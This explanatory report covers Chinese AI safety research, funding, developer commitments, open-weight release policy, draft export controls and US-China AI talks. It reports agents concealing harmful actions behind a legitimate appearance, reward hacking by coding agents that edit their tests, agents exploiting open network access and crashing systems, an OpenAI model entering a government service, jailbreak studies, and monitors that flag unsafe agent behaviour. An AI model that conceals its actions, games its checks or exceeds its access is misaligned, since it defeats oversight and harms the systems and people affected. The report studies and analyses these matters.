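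The researchers built scenarios in which an agent could complete the task only by acting maliciously, though it could also stop and report that the task was impossible. The rates therefore don't predict how often an office agent will misbehave. China Mobile, which was involved in the work, is also one of the lead drafters of China's mandatory standard on agent safety.

Yang Min's team at Fudan reached a related conclusion with AutoControl Arena. Testers usually either build an environment by hand, which is slow, or let a language model invent one, which leads to inconsistencies. The Fudan system runs the files, databases and tools as real code, and uses a language model only for dialogue and other flexible parts. Weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones concealed what they were doing and made it look legitimate. If that pattern holds, fewer obvious failures in a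 new model don't necessarily mean it is safer.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG is a monitor that reads the record of what an agent has done, flags unsafe behaviour and explains where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory released it in three sizes, together with ATBench, a set of 500 human-checked agent records involving about 1,575 tools. The laboratory reports that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it made both the monitor and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

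Tianjin University's AIR detects an incident while an agent is running, guides the agent through containing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The paper reports success rates above 90 percent for detecting an incident, repairing it and removing the cause.

Security researchers responded quickly when the AI agent OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Nanjing University and CAICT disclosed one of its vulnerabilities and supplied a patch. Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed a five-layer scheme for securing the agent, and Beijing-AISI published an audit tool. A patch like this is more useful to users than most benchmark papers, but it adds at most one paper to a publication count.

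Zeng Yi's group at the Institute of Automation has done one of the larger studies of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. In *PandaGuard* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues ran 19 attacks against 49 models and 12 defences. No defence was best in every respect. The results also depended on which automated judge decided whether an answer was harmful, so safety scores from two Chinese laboratories may not be comparable if they used different judges.

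Zeng is more pessimistic than these studies might suggest. He told the *People's Daily* in January 2026 that current safety approaches will probably not work on superintelligent AI, and that countries should slow the race towards it.

### Reward hacking at Alibaba and DeepSeek

Developers train many agents by trial and error, scoring each attempt. Reward hacking happens when an agent finds a way to raise its score without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests that its program is supposed to pass. OpenAI identified this behaviour as a main cause of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

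Alibaba's Qwen team, a leading developer, published a paper in June 2026 on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concludes that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" (quoted by Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). They consider it inevitable when developers keep optimising a model towards an imperfect goal. This implies that every company training agents this way, inside or outside China, will always have to manage the problem.

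DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model described one way to limit reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its answers are scored. Developers often use a second AI model to score the answers, but DeepSeek found that such a scorer could be exploited in large-scale training. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek instead used fixed rules, such as checking whether the final answer was correct or whether the code passed its tests. Fixed rules work well when a question has one right answer, but they help less with an agent that can access the files that contain its tests. DeepSeek has since developed measures aimed at agents, which Concordia AI covered in its brief of 15 October 2026.

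### Where to find the research

| Where | What it carries | Language | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, an online archive of preprints | Most technical papers, often months before formal publication | English | Moderators screen submissions, without peer review |
| International conferences and journals | Technical papers | English | Other researchers, before acceptance |
| Chinese journals | Law and policy; some technical work and surveys | Chinese, often with an English abstract | Editors and outside reviewers |
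| Think-tank reports | Surveys, test results, proposals | Chinese; Concordia AI also publishes in English | Usually only the institution itself |
| Model cards and technical reports | How a company trained and tested a model | Often English | Usually only the company |
| WeChat accounts | News of papers, lecture texts, commentary | Chinese | The account's editors, within censorship rules |
| Forums at the World AI Conference (WAIC) | Speeches, panel discussions, launches of reports | Chinese and English | Organisers choose the speakers |

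arXiv is the best place to begin for technical work. Its weakness is that a striking claim can travel widely before anyone has examined it, as happened with Fudan's first paper on self-replication. An analyst can check whether a conference later accepted the paper and whether the authors changed their claims on the way. ICLR, one of the large machine learning conferences, publishes its reviews, so readers can see what the reviewers doubted.

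Company research is seldom peer reviewed. DeepSeek's R1 paper is an exception. DeepSeek added material on safety during the review, and *Nature* published the paper in September 2025 together with the reviewers' comments.

Model cards are a poor source for Chinese companies' own safety tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found a published safety result for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

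The longer technical papers are more informative. In them, Colville found reports of agents using network access that their test environments had left open, and of agents crashing a company's internal systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged somebody else's systems. Either no such incident has happened or nobody has published a report of one. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

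The developer Z.ai used to list on its website the software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

An analyst who reads only English papers will see most of the engineering and very little of the legal argument. For example, two scholars at Tongji University's law school proposed a national centre to assess open-source AI, and most foreign readers learned of it through a newsletter summary. CAICT's long reports also appear in Chinese first, and volunteers translate some of them in parts.

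Much of this material circulates on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Universities and institutes publish there through their own accounts, sometimes before or instead of on their websites. For example, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) presents the latest international scientific report on AI safety for a governance centre at Fudan, and the centre's English page refers readers to WeChat for the original.

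Popular accounts also carry foreign ideas into China. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on AI risk. The next day, the account AI Era posted a faithful and rather breathless summary, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Such posts show what Chinese readers can learn about the Western debate, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese researchers think, and any technical claims in them should always be checked against the paper.

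WAIC is useful mainly for learning what senior people want to say publicly. At Concordia AI's forum there in July 2026, Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan and foreign speakers, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discussed open weights, self-improving AI and global governance. Institutions also time their releases for the conference, so July is a good month to watch for new frameworks and test results.

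### Who pays, and who can make a career of it

Chinese safety research depends on the state, universities and companies. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, by Nick Corvino, argues that money limits the field more than ideology does, and that independent groups have "basically no money". The large institutions with money, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, all have missions wider than safety, and their safety teams compete for resources with colleagues who build models or promote industry.

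Donors have done little to fill the gap. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total. Most donations go to established causes such as health and education. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or almost 10 percent, but EconoTimes notes that the statistics have no separate category for AI safety. Corvino estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety is $250 million to $600 million a year, but nobody has published a comparable figure for China.

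Foreign donors can't easily fund this work. A 2016 law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. If it funds a temporary project, the money must pass through the partner's bank account, and the partner must record it separately. In the years after the law took effect, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90 percent of their money from abroad to getting 80–90 percent of it within China.

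ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors that guide companies through the government's filing process, and more formal firms that sell safety services. Because customers pay them to get products approved, the market favours content checks and paperwork over research on loss of control.

Limited funding leaves few careers in AI safety in China. Corvino met talented graduates in Beijing who wanted to work on AI risk full-time but found almost nowhere to do so. He writes that, apart from a poorly funded PhD or one of a handful of posts, the subject is closer to a hobby in China than a profession. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the lack of a non-profit sector as the deepest structural difference from the United States, where a few people with an unusual idea can persuade one rich donor to fund them.

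Even without an American-style donor system, paper output rose by more than half in the ten months to April 2026, so universities and state laboratories can evidently support a good deal of research. The shortage of donor money probably affects which questions researchers ask. A student who needs a grant, a company partner or a job afterwards has good reason to study attacks on agents, which regulators and employers already worry about. The Peking University and Fudan papers address stranger questions, but they came from established groups under senior professors. Someone outside such a group would find it much harder to spend three years on an idea that neither a ministry nor a company had asked for.

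## Company safety commitments and the release of open-weight models

Safety research does little good unless model developers act on it. Chinese developers have signed safety pledges, described some of their tests and, in 2026, changed how they train or release several models.

Most of the public evidence about leading Chinese developers concerns pledges and observed practices rather than published safety policies. A pledge is a promise about future conduct, usually worded generally enough for many companies to sign. An observed practice is something a company has already done, such as holding back a model's weights, and outsiders can often check it. In a published safety policy, a company says which tests it will run, which results it would consider dangerous and what it would do about them. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

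### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT leads. They included DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to Concordia AI. The signatories agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's development, and made six more specific promises. The table compares these promises with later evidence about Chinese developers in general, some of whom may not have signed.

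| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Give resources to dedicated safety teams | ByteDance has a new safety department |
| Test models rigorously, for example by red-teaming | Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights |
| Strengthen data security | Hard to judge from outside |
| Secure AI software and hardware | Some technical papers describe agents crashing a company's own systems |
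| Be more transparent and allow outside oversight | Nine developers published safety results for 31 of 857 models |
| Advance frontier safety research, particularly on agents and robots | Alibaba and DeepSeek have published work on reward hacking |

CAICT then asked the signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. It referred them to the OpenAI and Anthropic policies and encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk. CAICT wanted the answers to compile good practice for the industry, so a company could answer every question without disclosing anything to the public.

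Companies still disclose little publicly, judging by the count of 31 models. Colville adds that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. An employee who saw such a laboratory break a commitment would have no obvious way to report it.

The text also asks for less than its closest foreign counterpart, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the Seoul summit of May 2024 and have been signed by three Chinese companies. Those commitments put more emphasis on defining thresholds for critical risks. Without a threshold, a company could red-team a model, find a serious danger, take some modest countermeasure, release the model anyway and still claim to have complied.

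### Six developers compared

Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) found that by November 2026 several leading companies were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber skills and stronger defensive ones. The table combines these findings with those from Colville, Concordia AI and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

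| Company | Its main models | Known step before release | Public evidence on results or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Open weights | Registered with the government for open release | Safety material in its peer-reviewed R1 paper |
| Alibaba | Mixed; the newest Qwen flagship came out without weights | Reduced offensive cyber ability | Research on reward hacking |
| ByteDance | Doubao is closed | Expanded its safety testing | New safety department |
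| Z.ai | Open weights, after a delay for GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and warned affected organisations | List of vulnerabilities, since removed |
| Moonshot | Open weights for Kimi K3 | Reduced cyber ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Foreign governments have tested Kimi K3 |
| Tencent | Released Hy4 in November 2026 | Removed some cyber functions from Hy4 | Its chief AI scientist has spoken publicly about the risks |

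Z.ai's preparations are the best documented of the six. DeepSeek's entry is the weakest, because registering for export is not evidence of what a model can do.

Information on safety staff is especially scarce. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Setting up a department is a clearer commitment than signing a pledge, but whether its head can delay a product matters most. ByteDance can still correct or withdraw Doubao after launch, an advantage that open-weight developers lack.

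Alibaba's decision to keep its newest flagship closed may be less significant than it appears. The company had earlier kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, attributes mainly to business. Alibaba is a large cloud provider and earns more if customers run Qwen on its servers. It then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host the model. Cheung and Wang recount Chinese media reports of an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish all the weights and managers cared more about sales.

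The reasons for reducing cyber skills are also mixed. Ding and Anderson link the reductions to an October 2026 government proposal to ban exports of AI that can attack critical systems. But Z.ai had already held back GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a different reason, which was that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become good enough to do real harm.

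### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a delay

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, and in widely used VMware and Apache software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of this risk and used the time to conduct security reviews and alert the affected organisations. Z.ai also offered to use a GLM model to scan open-source projects for flaws.

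This is called a staged release, in which defenders benefit from the model before the company releases it to everyone. Z.ai had not published the weights by 14 August but did so before the end of the month, so the organisations had a few weeks at most to repair their software. That is enough time to fix a well-maintained program, but many hospitals and small companies take much longer to install an update. A delay also does not protect against flaws that only later users of the model will find.

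Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public. It later removed the list of vulnerabilities from its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the delay achieved.

A company may delay publishing a model's weights after announcing it for reasons other than safety. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. An analyst would need evidence of what the company did in those 11 days before calling this a staged release for safety.

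Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot later removed dangerous cyber data from a model's training, yet the model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. One likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to keep. The benchmark may also reward finding flaws, a skill that defenders need as much as attackers do. The filtering may still have removed some of the most directly harmful knowledge.

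### What foreign governments found in Kimi K3

The American and British governments jointly evaluated how capable recent leading Chinese models, including Kimi K3, were at offensive cyber tasks and whether their safeguards would stop them from attempting those tasks. They rated the models significantly behind the best American ones. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to Webster.

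The second finding concerns only attempts, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended network. The finding about capability matters more for an open-weight model. Good safeguards would have made casual misuse harder, but a determined attacker could have trained them away.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Suppose an American company's model reaches a dangerous level of cyber skill in January, and the company lets only trusted organisations use it. On this estimate, a Chinese open-weight model would reach the same level between May and August, and nobody could limit who used it. Defenders can therefore treat the lag as a rough guide to how long they have to prepare.

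Other evidence fits this range. Webster describes a consensus in Silicon Valley that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind. Mythos 5 was already in use by 12 June, when the US government blocked foreigners from using it, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). If Moonshot's new model nearly matched it about five months later, the gap had neither closed nor grown much.

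The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the lag could be quite different for biology or for agents that act alone over long periods. It also doesn't show how an experienced team would do with the model, since a real attack also needs people, computing power and a target. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors a much longer lag than this estimate in May, when he said China was two years behind because it had only 5 percent of America's computing power. But he was talking about resources, and a company can partly make up for a lack of chips with better engineering.

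### Influence abroad and misuse that nobody can recall

For the Chinese government, the strongest argument for open weights is their wide adoption abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by March 2026. About 70 percent of derivative models there are now based on a Chinese model, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Singapore's national AI programme has also built a model on Qwen.

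Releasing open-weight models benefits companies in ways that are hard to get by other means. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that a Chinese company has to publish its models to enter the American market, because Americans won't accept its online service. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model whose weights are public, which reduces developers' dependence on Nvidia. The Chinese government, banks and armed forces can run such a model offline on confidential data, without worrying that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

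Some Chinese scholars hope for political influence as well. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries adopting Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. That may be optimistic, since foreign developers can download Qwen without reading any Chinese policy. Lawfare argues more modestly that having others build on one's models is an advantage that compounds over time.

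Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. It instead used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose lack of restrictions worries safety researchers but made the model useful in this emergency.

The main argument against releasing open weights is that publication is permanent. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this concern at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Neither the developer nor the regulator can recall published weights, or track them once people have modified and shared them. Attackers already use Chinese models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The hackers could have used a hosted version, so this doesn't prove that the attacks depended on open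 weights.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little for China's security. Few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, he argued, and the one government that does, the United States, already has better models. The argument is reasonable as applied to foreign states but less convincing as applied to criminals, who may need only a few copies running against poorly protected targets. It also depends on today's hardware prices, and the weights will still be available when computing is cheaper.

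Releasing only the safe models would depend on good tests. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, so officials will sometimes misjudge which models are safe to release. A developer can quickly correct such a mistake with a closed model, but can't recall open weights that others have already downloaded.

### Xi's speech and two ways to read it

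Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in the middle of this debate, and set out four views on international AI development. In the first, he said countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

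The first line is not clearly a promise to keep publishing weights, though many foreign readers took it as one. Chinese planners already used "open source and openness" in 2017, when they meant open software and the sharing of technology in general. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that the speech did not explicitly commit China to open-source models.

Xi's mention of loss of control was newer. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor calls it his first known use of the term about AI specifically, after a broader warning in January about future technologies. The same contributor doubts that Xi meant alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it, although Xi's reference to risks "inherent" in AI might suggest he did.

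Webster concludes that the leadership hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. He expects officials to restrict open releases only when risks that they can't reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits, and considers what might change their minds:

- Political dissent is unlikely to do it, because the state already monitors the platforms through which anyone could reach a large audience.
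- Cyber attacks could, but China's networks were vulnerable before these models existed, so no particular level of skill is an obvious trigger.
- A demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might alarm leaders. They could still respond with other measures, such as filtering the training data.
- An American laboratory would probably meet any novel danger first, which would give Chinese officials some time to react.

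Cheung and Wang think the government is moving towards tiered control. Their best evidence is a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University at the Supreme People's Court roundtable. Under it, developers would only have to file their basic models with the authorities. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and companies would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar companies from publishing any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to the public.

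When Cheung and Wang wrote in August, the discussion was still mostly among scholars. The two readings also differ less than they seem to, because Chen's scheme sets out proposed tiers but someone still has to decide how much risk puts a model in the top one, and Webster thinks officials have not made that decision.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could lead the government to reverse its policy on open weights. She thinks it would then close off access rather than share what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. If she is right, foreign researchers would lose access to new models and to information about the incident at the same time.

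### From the closed-door talks to Announcement 48

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the Ministry of Commerce had begun discussing export limits with companies by June 2026, and that the NDRC was also involved. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. According to OODA Loop's summary of the reports, *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, one option was to stop foreigners from downloading weights while still letting them use the models online. Officials also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

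The published proposal is milder. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and the other 17 could be exported only with a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

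The draft would restrict the core technology of large models, including weights, key checkpoints, source code and training methods, if a model meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines each condition.

| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations | None; the largest used about a fifth of that |
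| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten on a recognised ranking | Uncertain, since rankings disagree |

The third condition is the broadest. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, how much people use it, or its safety, so a developer could need a licence because its model was unusually safe. The draft separately restricts models trained on "important data", an official category of sensitive information. A model would need to meet only this condition or the size threshold, although The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the two as applying together.

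The draft's effect on open weights depends on the exceptions, which the ministry explained in answers to reporters. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces those answers in full.

| How a covered model would reach foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a programming interface, website or app | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
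| As newly published open weights | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Installed on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Installed on a customer's servers abroad | Covered, apparently with an ordinary licence |

Under an automatic licence, a company reports the export and can then go ahead almost at once. Concordia AI concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether they will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. They could easily be both, because officials would know about each release in advance and could later make the reporting procedure stricter.

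One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the ministries adopt the final catalogue, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state-media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The public could comment on the rest of the announcement until 15 November. It was still a draft on 17 November, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies not to treat the proposed exceptions as already in force.

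The draft partly supports Cheung and Wang's prediction, because it treats models differently according to their capability. But the automatic licence would let a company publish a frontier model without any test, whereas Chen wanted such models to pass a security assessment. Webster's view therefore still holds on testing, the question that matters most to safety researchers.

### A hard case: an open model that can write malware

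The six prohibited AI items include systems that are highly successful at generating and running malicious code, escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment) or copying themselves. The chatbot registration test doesn't cover these dangers. Companies can't get a licence of any kind for a prohibited technology.

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a general-purpose model with 2.5 trillion parameters and plans to publish it. The model needs a licence because of its size, and the company would get one automatically. The company's testers then find that the model can write and run working malware. If the model as a whole counts as prohibited technology, the company can't publish the weights.

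The company could argue that the ban covers only specialised attack tools. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is designed mainly for a sensitive use, and this one isn't. The ministry could reply that the designers' intent makes no difference to an attacker who downloads the weights. The answer depends on how the final catalogue defines the item and its benchmarks.

Under the interim system, exporters judge for themselves whether they need to register a technology. A company that never tests its model for malware can more easily say it had no reason to think the item applied. The rule could therefore discourage the testing that safety researchers want, unless officials also run particular tests themselves or require companies to run them.

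The company could train the model to be worse at cyber attacks, as Tencent and Moonshot have done, though someone who downloads it may be able to train some of the skill back in. The company could also keep the weights private and sell online access. The draft exempts online access to restricted models, but the ministry's answers don't extend the exemption to prohibited ones. An export rule wouldn't stop the company from using the same model inside China.

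## Who speaks for China abroad on AI safety

An export rule can slow the spread of a dangerous Chinese model, but a foreign government worried about such a model will also want to raise its concerns with China directly. It can do so through official talks, where people act for their governments; unofficial dialogues, where scientists and former officials speak only for themselves; or multilateral bodies, where many states negotiate texts and programmes.

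| Channel | Who takes part for China | What it can deliver | What it can't deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks with the United States | Vice Premier He Lifeng, with ministries | Agreements between governments, an alert line, exchanges on testing | New duties for developers, unless a Chinese agency then writes a rule |
| Expert dialogues | Scientists, law and policy professors, some former officials | Joint statements, shared definitions, advice to leaders at home | Promises on behalf of the state or a company |
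| Multilateral bodies | Top leaders announce initiatives; the Foreign Ministry negotiates | Declarations, training, common standards | So far, any inspection or testing of models |

Sheehan sees the same problem throughout the Chinese system. The people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while those with power often lack both the experience and the desire to talk to foreigners. The CAC, for example, knows the most about compulsory testing but has dealt little with foreign officials on technical questions. Sheehan would put it in charge of a working group rather than the whole delegation.

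### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks when they met near San Francisco. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, which also included MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission. Sheehan believes the American delegation came only from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

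Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that both sides called the meeting constructive, though the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. No second round followed. Specialists in American relations led the Chinese side, and Sheehan thinks the ministry's arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's AI work, would be a better choice to lead.

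The idea came up again at the Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". The Chinese announcement gave no time frame, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching American statement at the time.

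Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported in July that Beijing expected to spend a month choosing which ministries to send to the talks, and that it wanted the talks to be technical rather than political.

The first exchange nevertheless took place inside the trade negotiations. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

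Sheehan had thought He Lifeng was the most logical counterpart for Bessent, because the two already handled economic relations together. He is also a Politburo member, so he can get ministries to attend and carry a message to the top. But he is an economic official, and a conversation about whether a model can hide its abilities from testers would still need people from the CAC's system or a laboratory.

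Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their governments described the agreement differently. The table draws on Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

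| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subjects | Bessent later expected testing before release, human authority over important decisions, and incident alerts | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A direct way to notify the other side swiftly | A communication channel |

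The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied politely when reporters asked about the change, according to 新京报's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), but Chinese statements have kept "artificial intelligence". The American term isn't evidence that China has agreed to negotiate about systems far more capable than people.

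### The round due in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump travelled to Shenzhen a week later for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

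Chinese developers must assess a public chatbot before they can register it, but the assessment mostly concerns content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the United States began building a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities under an executive order of June 2026, but that participation is voluntary. Officials from the two countries could compare these systems without having to reveal a model's secrets.

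When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese account described no specific safety mechanism.

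Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Until China confirms the understanding in writing, it rests on Bessent's account of the talks.

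The Shenzhen summit and the dialogue round were separate events. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary published by the business outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Its caption still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. UDN reported in the undated *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting on the 27th, and that He and Bessent had chaired the September exchange.

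Neither government is known to have announced by early December that the round took place, and no outcome is public. It may have been held without an announcement, or it may have been delayed. UDN also says the two sides agreed in September only to meet sometime in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

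A delay could easily have been unrelated to AI safety. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Including AI in the trade consultations gives the AI talks a senior Chinese leader and a regular timetable, but also exposes them to disputes over chips and tariffs.

### What the incident channel still lacks

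The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but as of mid-November public statements did not say who would staff it, which incidents each side had to report or how the other should respond. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A recent accident shows how hard the criteria would be to write. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Whoever wrote the criteria would have to decide how they would apply if the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead.

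The developer would first have to notice the intrusion and tell Washington. An official there would then have to decide whether an intrusion that exposed no personal records was "serious". If the official sent a notice, the response would depend heavily on who received it in Beijing, and any of three bodies could plausibly handle such notices for China. CNCERT, the cybersecurity body under the CAC, could help the breached ministry fix the vulnerability. The Ministry of State Security would be more inclined to ask whether the "accident" was espionage. The Foreign Ministry would probably have to ask one of the other two what the notice meant.

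Open-weight models make the reverse case harder. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving "its" models. If criminals in a third country downloaded Kimi K3 and used it against an American hospital, the model would be Chinese, but the Chinese government might learn of the attack from the news. The channel could still help if the two governments agree to use it to request technical information from each other as well as to send warnings.

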